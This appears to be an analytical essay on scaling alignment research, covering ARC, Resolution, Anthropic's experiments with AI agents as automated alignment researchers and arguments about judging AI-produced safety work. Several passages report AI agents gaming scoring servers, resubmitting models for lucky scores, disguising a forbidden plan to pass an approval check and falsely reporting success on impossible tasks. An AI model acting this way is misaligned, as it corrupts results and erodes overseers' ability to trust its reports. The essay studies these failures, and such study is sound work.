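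Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 and expects ARC to grow rapidly. ARC invites researchers for one to three months, expects to offer about half of them permanent jobs, and pays most staff $150,000–400,000 a year. It also wants someone to lead the automation of its research. Unlike MIRI, which expanded while it was still looking for the right concepts, ARC has already found some precise questions for new staff to work on.

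### Resolution

Resolution, which launched in June 2026 as Sequent, plans to be much larger, with the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. McAleese's four theory groups had 12 staff between them, though Resolution's total will include engineers and people who run experiments. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads it.

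AI companies mostly train a model, look for faults and fix them. Resolution wants good reasons to expect safe behaviour before anyone trains a superintelligent system, because people may not get a chance to fix its faults afterwards. One possible reason is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare if people use enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution therefore plans to make assumptions about how training works, prove results from them, and then make real training match the assumptions as closely as it can.

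In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described a more modest success. Resolution would identify an obstacle, show in theory and in small experiments that one training method overcomes it and another doesn't, and tell the companies which to try. Reed, who conducted the interview, added in his summary that evidence of a fundamental obstacle would also be useful, since it could justify slowing down.

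#### Lines of theory that fill each other's gaps

Resolution gives two main reasons for putting many theorists in one organisation. The first is that different lines of theory can solve each other's problems. Its main example pairs learning theory with scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people supervise work they can't check alone.

Debate, one form of scalable oversight, has a known weakness. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed flaws in the rules until she found one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong. Training AI systems through such debates might therefore reward them for making confusing arguments.

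How serious this is depends on what a network learns in training. If it becomes better at supporting claims than at finding evidence against them, false claims can win. The theory of debate can't predict whether that will happen, but a theory of learning might. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, the mathematics of models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Resolution hopes it will show when during training an intervention has the most effect, which it compares to finding the knobs on a machine. Learning theory doesn't determine how to set the knobs, but scalable oversight might.

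Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem is another reason to combine the two, because a guarantee for debate would need something besides feedback about behaviour, such as knowledge of how networks learn.

Whether combining theories beats pursuing them separately depends on how likely partial success is. If two theories each have a 10% chance of solving the problem alone, the chance that at least one does is 19%. If each instead has a 50% chance of supplying half of a joint solution, the chance of getting both halves is 25%, which is better, but at 40% it falls to 16%. Resolution's argument therefore holds only if partial successes are common and fit together. Its launch announcement explains what the two theories should offer each other, but doesn't describe a result they have produced together.

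This differs from what Soares meant by stacking, because the handful of research directors don't have to follow the same direction. They will choose their own topics, hire their own teams and report to Irving. Resolution wants them in the same building so that they can share ideas weekly, which would give them about 150 exchanges in three years, compared with about six if they shared ideas every six months. After its programme failed in 2020, MIRI also considered hosting varied approaches that could learn from each other, but it turned to policy.

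#### Theory as a filter

The second reason is that AI agents can produce far more research than people can check. Resolution thinks theory will help separate real progress from apparent progress, because a computer can check a formal proof. In its view, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". It also expects theory to be easier to automate, since AI systems do best on tasks with checkable answers.

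A made-up example shows the value of using two kinds of check. Suppose agents propose 100 ideas, of which five are good. An experiment that all the good ideas and a fifth of the bad ones pass leaves five good ideas and 19 bad ones. If a theoretical check is equally reliable and its errors are independent of the experiment's, applying it as well leaves only about four bad ideas. Together, the two checks raise the share of good ideas from 5% to 57%.

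But both checks may miss the same mistake. If researchers start with a poor definition of honesty, they can prove a theorem about it and design an experiment to measure it, and the definition can pass both checks. Resolution accepts that its theories will be simplified and that even a formal proof will leave room for doubt. It also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems lack the best human researchers' judgement about what to prove. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Resolution cites, discusses these dangers in more detail.

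#### The $160 million grant

Resolution set out to raise $100–150 million and then announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, at first its only funder. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The firm part alone would have covered MIRI's spending for about 14 years at the 2020 rate. The final decision came six weeks after the first conversation, so a promising theory group with well-known leaders evidently doesn't have to wait long for money.

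Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage for other groups. Its first staff already worked on alignment, and several were running the Alignment Project, so at the start it mainly moved people between organisations. Resolution doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of supervision, but it hopes to work with organisations that do. A small part of the grant will go to researchers elsewhere.

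Resolution also acknowledges that all its approaches could fail, and that automation may not work in time even if the AI systems involved aren't scheming. It is pursuing several approaches because it doesn't know of one that is very likely to succeed.

### What money has bought so far

With funding, organisations have been able to assemble people for theoretical work. MIRI came close to its hiring target, AFFINE brought thirty people together for a month, and Resolution began with two established teams. It is much less clear that funding has produced ideas. Three people wrote the vault report and five wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, while MIRI's larger programme ended without a result that its leaders wanted to pursue.

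This doesn't show that small groups are better. Many small groups produce nothing memorable, and people rarely write about them. Those who did have influential ideas also needed time and someone to pay their salaries. Nobody has yet given fifty theorists several years to work on different approaches, which is roughly what Soares suggested in 2022.

Resolution may come close to testing this, but its staff count and number of papers will be weak evidence of whether the grant produced new ideas. Better measures would be how many of its researchers are new to alignment and how many of its results required contributions from two of its divisions. The evidence would be stronger still if an AI company adopted a training method because of Resolution's theory and the method then worked on a more capable model.

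## Experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents could enlarge the field without anyone recruiting or training more people. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, set out a plan for this in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that people only need to build a system that does alignment research better than they do and that they can trust to do it, and that this system can then help them work out how to align superintelligent AI. He thought people could check its work because judging research is usually easier than producing it.

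In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to carry out a plan like this. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, run it on a very large scale, and solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his staff had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised share. The episode is weak evidence about whether the plan can work, because the models of 2024 could not yet do research on their own.

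### A weak teacher and a strong student

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he and four others tested the idea in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave AI agents a problem that the Superalignment team had studied in 2023. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model stands in for people and a larger model stands in for a system that knows more than they do. The small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the larger model learns from those labels. Researchers want the larger model to end up performing better than the small one.

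Here the models had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.25.

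Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. In the example above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and could use a forum for sharing results, a store for code, and a server that scored its attempts without revealing the correct answers.

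One of their methods, which scored 0.93, relies partly on consistency. A model that prefers reply A to reply B should still prefer A when B comes first. The method adjusts the student until its answers are confident and stay the same when the replies are swapped, which can be checked without correct labels. The researchers had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

The agents had some advantages over the two people. If the people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the people's code. Because the agents could request a score as often as they liked, they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

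### Nine agents, few ideas

The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. They also ran a second team of nine agents without assigned directions. Those agents soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, or a little below 0.69.

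Trammell expected this duplication from copies of one system, and giving each agent a sentence of guidance apparently removed much of it. But the researchers ran only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. A fixed sequence of steps hurt their performance because it prevented them from running a quick, small test before committing to a full experiment. A long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also hurt performance. The list was weighted towards self-training, and many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice.

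How the agents shared results also mattered. They did best when the system copied everyone's findings into each agent's workspace, so that agents could browse them and find things they would not have searched for. Trammell would call this parallelization technology. Wen and colleagues drew these last lessons from development runs that they didn't repeat at full scale.

### High scores that did not travel

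The researchers tested whether the agents had found general methods by applying the two best to new tasks, changing only the methods' settings. The top method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47, still twice the human baseline, on judging computer code. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied on the student's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

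The researchers then tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they applied the idea badly, because they asked the model for a one-word choice between two replies without letting it reason first. Another possible reason is that the idea depended on the model having clear preferences between replies, and those preferences were weak on Anthropic's data.

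The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting attempts helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

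The $18,000 therefore bought a large gain on one dataset, partial gains on two others and no measurable gain on a commercial model. The method that transferred well was useful, but people had to run the extra tests to identify it.

### Ten alignment failures

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), dealt with faults closer to those of commercial models. Agents worked on ten of them, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

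For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. Each trial took about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored each result on three to five public tests and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

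One method for reducing deception shows the kind of idea that worked. A small model may correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, yet repeat "Sydney" after reading a document that makes that claim. If researchers train it to contradict such documents, it may learn to contradict everything. The agent therefore built pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could succeed only by distinguishing between them.

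Each method is scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closes on each test. These shares are combined with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

These gains carried over better than those in April. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the fault in nearly all simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke it.

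Using a variety of tests seems to have been important. When Chen and colleagues let a team optimise against a single test of hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. The method also did well on another test, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a third and widened the gap by 12% on a fourth. Three teams that each worked with a single test of resistance to harmful requests barely improved, on average, on the tests they hadn't seen.

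#### Against 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours per idea to design a training method. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, costs roughly $130 in model fees, excluding the cost of training the models. Eight hours of one person's work costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour the study paid.

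However, the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per fault. The best of 150 noisy scores will also look better than it is. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while people closed 20%, but this compares the best methods the agents found with the average of six first attempts by people. The agents' lead over the best human idea on deception was only about 20%. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the 28 in the study.

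The results show that trying many methods can beat several hours of thought by experienced researchers, at least when a computer can score each attempt within an hour, but they don't show what the same researchers would have achieved with 150 attempts, as the agents had.

Starting from people's ideas didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that each began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of agents had read the same survey of earlier research by people, so the experiment tested whether a new suggestion from an expert helps beyond what the published literature already provides.

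#### A stronger model, and some cheating

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the measured gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is the arrangement Leike had in mind, in which a weaker system helps to align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the audit scores behind these figures, and the audit covered only ten faults, while Anthropic's full training has to cover many more.

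A separate AI monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Some agents had imitated the format of a test in their training data, and some had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved methods. None of the 39 became a reported result. The rate includes only cheating the monitor could recognise, and these agents mostly wrote down their intentions.

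The web version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), has a more cautious title than the paper. It drops the word "reliably" and says that the methods "largely" preserved the models' other abilities.

### What more agents add

Neither study varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same, so neither measured how much faster fifty agents would be than five. But in the sycophancy runs, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, which gives some idea of what the agents gained from each other.

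| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Internet, literature survey and shared forum | 23.3% |
| Internet and survey, no forum | 17.1% |
| Survey and forum, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

Without the forum, five agents searched separately and closed about six points less of the gap. Removing internet access appeared to improve the result by the same amount, which is hard to believe. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same setup differ by more than this, so the forum result is only weak evidence that sharing results helps.

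In a better-replicated test, Chen and colleagues examined whether agents search more widely if they start in different places. They ran teams working on resistance to harmful requests, giving seven teams no human idea, seven one idea shared by all five agents, and seven a different idea for each agent. They measured the variety of methods with Shannon entropy, where H bits is equivalent to 2ᴴ equally common types of method.

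Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits (about 3.7 types), and teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits (2.8 types). The difference disappeared after about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all teams were down to about 1.3 types, and their final scores were similar.

This seems to contradict the April result, where different starting points helped a lot. The later test had seven teams of each kind instead of one, so its result for that fault is more reliable. The problems also differed. The August agents could read a survey of methods already known to work, and 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used the same published technique. If the literature already contains a good approach, converging on it may not hurt much. Nobody had a comparable solution to the April problem, and variety was worth more there. Conceptual alignment research is more like the April problem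 in this respect.

More attempts also brought diminishing returns. Averaged over the ten faults, a team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run. In a larger experiment, twelve agents worked for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. They found their best method with 80 hours left, and their next 112 attempts produced nothing better. A similar team on a smaller model was still improving on the last day.

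This can't settle whether extra researchers rarely produce an outstanding idea, the question raised by the argument about heavy tails. The score stops at 100%, which leaves no room for an idea ten times better than the rest. A new way of thinking about deception would get no more credit than a clever fix with the same test results.

Trammell's proposed experiment, in which larger and larger groups work on the same problem, would now be fairly cheap to run with AI agents. Running seven teams of each size (one, five and 25 agents) for 48 hours, at $4 per agent per hour, would cost about $42,000 in model fees, plus the cost of training. The experiment would give the field its first direct estimate of how much work agents duplicate as teams grow.

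### Choosing the next experiment

Extra agents help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Progress then depends on choosing experiments well, which is part of what researchers call "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. A person or AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran all the experiments. The eight AI research problems included making models resist hostile prompts, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of processor time.

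Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert on each problem. If the expert needs 20 hours of processor time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The experiments ran one after another on a single processor, so they show that AI can shorten part of the serial time as well as supply more labour, at least for experiments of this size. An expert would wait 23 days for a series of experiments that would take Opus 5.5 about ten days. The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of speeding up.

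The models still had weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see the rule.

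They also looked for new ideas. An AI model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published work, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs found no new components either. The human experts' submissions also had none, though 72% of them combined known parts in a new way. People evidently don't invent much in forty hours on a well-defined engineering problem, so these results don't show that AI models can't invent.

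### What the mathematical proofs imply

AI systems have shown more originality in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model with helping to solve long-open problems, and later results went further. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gave an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard logic problems are to solve. Many other results in computer science had relied on that assumption. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

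The claim that AI can only repeat or recombine what people have already worked out is therefore no longer plausible. The difficulty of the reasoning alone doesn't show that conceptual alignment research must wait for a few gifted people.

But in each of these cases, people had stated the problem exactly, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 existing problems written by people, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. This extraordinary result is also an example of breadth, since the model could work on every problem at the same time.

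The vault problem shows what this would change in alignment. Five years passed between the 2021 report and Friedl and colleagues' theorem. Suppose it took four and a half years to find the right definition and six months to prove the theorem. An AI system that proved the theorem in a day would have saved only about six months, whereas having the definition in 2021 might have saved years.

AI could also help people find better definitions. Given a precise definition of honesty, a system that is good at mathematics can look for a case that satisfies the definition even though the AI in it is misleading someone. The judges of the 2022 vault contest looked for such cases by hand. Researchers can revise a definition only after it fails, so finding failures faster would shorten this serial work. Someone still has to recognise that the case is a failure, and there is no formal test for that until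 the definition is right.

Resolution is relying on AI's strength in mathematics to speed up its theoretical work, but how much better AI is at mathematics than at other work varies between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 for software, three points above its overall score.

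In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that the real goal of research is understanding. In alignment, understanding also matters for a practical reason. A proof that a training method produces honest systems is useful only if someone understands its assumptions well enough to tell whether they hold for the system a company is about to release.

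### Choosing which problem to state

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) of the research group Forethought separates empirical research, which agents are already learning to do, from conceptual research, where nothing reliably shows whether someone has made progress. He counts choosing what to measure as conceptual work, even though the people who do the empirical research usually make that choice today.

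By that division, people did the conceptual part of both Anthropic experiments. They decided that a weak model teaching a strong one was a good stand-in for people supervising advanced AI. They also chose the ten faults and the tests for them. In the larger August runs, they foresaw that a model could look safer by refusing harmless requests, so they added a rule against it. Without this rule, the top attempt on the smaller of the two models would have been one that closed 48% of the gap but made the model less helpful. The best attempt that followed the rule closed less than 22%.

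Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible for problems with a reliable score, and the August results support it. Proposing many problems is less useful, because somebody has to choose between them.

AI models are not yet good at choosing between proposals for AI safety experiments, judging by one test. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, and models predicted which one they preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the original preference 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so much of the best model's margin over guessing may be luck.

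The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement reached 77% after discussion, but only for pairs where they felt confident and their scores were far apart. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worth doing, so the labels record only what experts liked. This supports Wentworth's claim that alignment lacks a clear signal of good work. Developers who train a model to match expert preferences may therefore teach it the field's current fashions.

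Epoch AI tested models on its own work and found similar weaknesses in a different subject. The tasks include planning research projects, and Epoch's staff grade the results by the standard they expect of each other. In October the leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up by Hong (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

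Those habits would matter most in a field without a paradigm. A model that can't identify which results matter could run thousands of experiments and still ignore the crucial result, as the early electricians ignored the bouncing chaff. These weaknesses may not last, since models are improving quickly. They also may not apply equally to alignment research, since Epoch's tasks concern trends in AI.

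Even if agents never choose a research problem, they can contribute to depth by giving people more time for harder questions. Wen and colleagues argue that time spent on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for vague ones. Suppose a research lead spends 60% of the week on well-specified experiments and agents take over all of them. The time left for harder questions rises from 40% to 100% of the week, which is 2.5 times as much. In practice, the lead will spend some of that time checking the agents' work, and the harm from undetected errors could far outweigh the time saved.

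No experiment has yet tested whether AI can pose good alignment problems, but one is possible. Agents and people could each write a dozen problem statements of the kind Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021, and a funder could offer them all, without the authors' names, to researchers looking for a project. After two years, the funder could count how many statements from each group other people had built on. A popular problem might still be the wrong one, so the count would measure influence rather than progress towards safe AI. But it would show whether people are still better than AI at posing problems, an ability the scored experiments do not test.

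## What a scalable research scheme would need to deliver

The evidence so far suggests six requirements for any scheme that tries to turn money, people or computing power into alignment progress. Each comes with a test that a funder could apply as easily to a training programme as to a team of AI agents. All six assume that the researchers are honestly trying to help. AI agents that sabotaged the work would require further precautions.

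### Problems that people can divide

Extra researchers save time only on work they can do in parallel (Amdahl's law). A scalable scheme therefore needs a supply of problems that different people can work on at the same time, and a way to combine their answers.

One way to create such problems is to restate part of alignment as a question for another discipline, as the Alignment Project does. Resolution cites research on explaining what neural networks know, which has produced conjectures in complexity theory. People from other parts of the field may be able to settle them.

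Dividing a problem can easily leave out the hard part. For example, fifty teams could each answer a question about how well language models describe videos, without getting closer to solving the diamond vault problem.

A funder can test a list of problems by asking how many of them a competent newcomer could start this week without waiting for someone else's results. The funder should also ask what would remain to be done if researchers solved every problem on the list. Someone outside the scheme should answer the second question, because the people who wrote the list probably think it is complete.

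### A way to tell real progress from apparent progress

A larger field produces more useful work and more useless work, and somebody has to tell them apart. In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can evaluate them:

- *"Number go up" research* has a clear measure, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Some alignment work is like this, including attempts to reduce how often a model flatters its users.
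- *Ordinary science* relies on experiments but has no single score. Biologists ask whether an experiment was well designed, what else might explain the result and what to try next.
- *Conceptual research* can't rely on experiments or formal proofs. People think and argue about it, but they never get to see the answer. Philosophy is the standard example, and alignment has its own, such as overall safety strategies and arguments about dangers that no existing system poses.

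Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, because people have a good record of judging work in physics and biology. He is more worried about conceptual research, since philosophers still disagree about very old questions. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research by his definition because physicists could test its predictions.

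AI's record so far fits this view. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points to rapid progress in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and argues that other sciences must remove their validation bottlenecks to speed up in the same way.

#### Does ordinary science need concepts too?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb the chemicals nerve cells release as signals, and found figures of about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both figures. The commenter thought one experiment rested on a false assumption, because it had apparently timed how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells, which isn't the same as reabsorption.

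Carlsmith agreed that science requires this kind of thinking. But he replied that an experiment can test a scientific explanation once somebody has suggested it, which makes science easier to evaluate than philosophy.

The commenter answered that people can check an idea only if someone suggests it. A person can usually confirm that an idea is missing once an AI reviewer points it out, but has nothing to check if the reviewer reports that nothing is missing. This is a serious problem for safety research, where the most dangerous mistake is to approve a flawed study.

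People also judge research by who produced it and how. You might trust a textbook on string theory partly because you know its authors are careful. According to Carlsmith, people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but may have less evidence that an AI agent is. If so, they need to check the agent's work more thoroughly to be equally confident in it.

#### Judging open-ended work

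*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions without a score. Each agent was given the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, six days, and $3,000 for model fees. The two agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

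Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Stronger models have also come out since the summer. But the agents didn't fail mainly for lack of criticism. They repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on.

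Acceptance by a conference is a poor substitute for expert grading. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the NeurIPS conference has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

A funder can test a scheme's reviewers by mixing sound studies with others that contain a serious planted mistake, then counting how many mistakes the reviewers catch and how many sound studies they reject. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a version for AI research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. Such tests can measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

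### Results that combine into one judgement of safety

A company about to release a powerful model has to decide whether it is safe, and separate papers don't answer that question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, May 2026) calls the final answer an "overall safety assessment" and treats it as an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

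Bowkis and his co-authors imagine a plan in which each generation of AI does much of the research needed to assess the next. They worry less about research that visibly fails, since people would at least know that they haven't solved the problem, than about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. People might then release a dangerous system and use it for the next assessment.

The argument begins with the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task doesn't. People may still do fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define one. The difficult cases are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

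Safety assessments involve at least two kinds of judgment. One is deciding how well a test predicts behaviour that nobody can safely observe. Researchers can't give a system a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they test honesty in artificial situations or study weaker models. The other is deciding how to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

#### Ten studies and one assumption

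Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a single correct study is enough to show that the model really is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten studies would be wrong if one shared assumption were false, and that this assumption has a 5% chance of being false. The risk is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, a theory that, roughly, explains an AI system's behaviour by the character it has learned to play.

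Checking the studies one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Each could still have a 10% chance of being wrong, half from the shared assumption and half from its own mistakes. Another ninety studies based on the same assumption would leave the risk at 5%. But adding one study that didn't need the assumption, and had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, would reduce the risk to about 0.5%.

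With real evidence, it is harder to tell which results depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can be dependent even if no two of them seem connected. These connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

#### Why errors made by AI may be harder to find

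Human researchers make all these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find.

Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A reviewer used to checking human work might never look at the file name.

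Copies of one AI system also share the same training, so their papers are more likely to contain the same errors. The copies can write far more papers than people can, which leaves reviewers with less time for each paper and more possible connections between papers to trace. An argument that a superintelligent system is safe may eventually rely on ideas no human can follow.

The point about training is the most convincing, because it follows from how developers already build these systems. There is also evidence that current agents produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But people caught those cases. To show that AI errors are harder to find, someone would have to give the same reviewers comparable research by people and by AI, and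 count the errors they missed in each.

Good record-keeping can remove some of the difficulty. In Anthropic's August experiments, Chen and colleagues made every agent write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results. An AI monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they didn't match. This makes it harder for an agent to invent a justification afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the tests measure the right thing.

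#### Two possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks. One relies on generalisation, where training an agent on one task also makes it better at another. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it also learns to design a better test. But nobody can measure whether this has worked unless they can already judge the new test. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may have learned nothing useful about it.

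The other remedy is scalable oversight, which includes debate and typically breaks a difficult question into smaller ones. This helps if the smaller questions are easier, but some will still be matters of opinion, such as how much an experiment on one model says about the next. Existing methods also rely on the answers being easy to combine, as they are in a logical argument. They don't have a good way to combine ten probabilities that may all depend on one assumption.

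Some partial solutions exist. Safety engineers in other industries have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what people learned from it. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and its accuracy would be the score. People would have much less to check, but an error shared by all the original research could easily survive in the shorter version.

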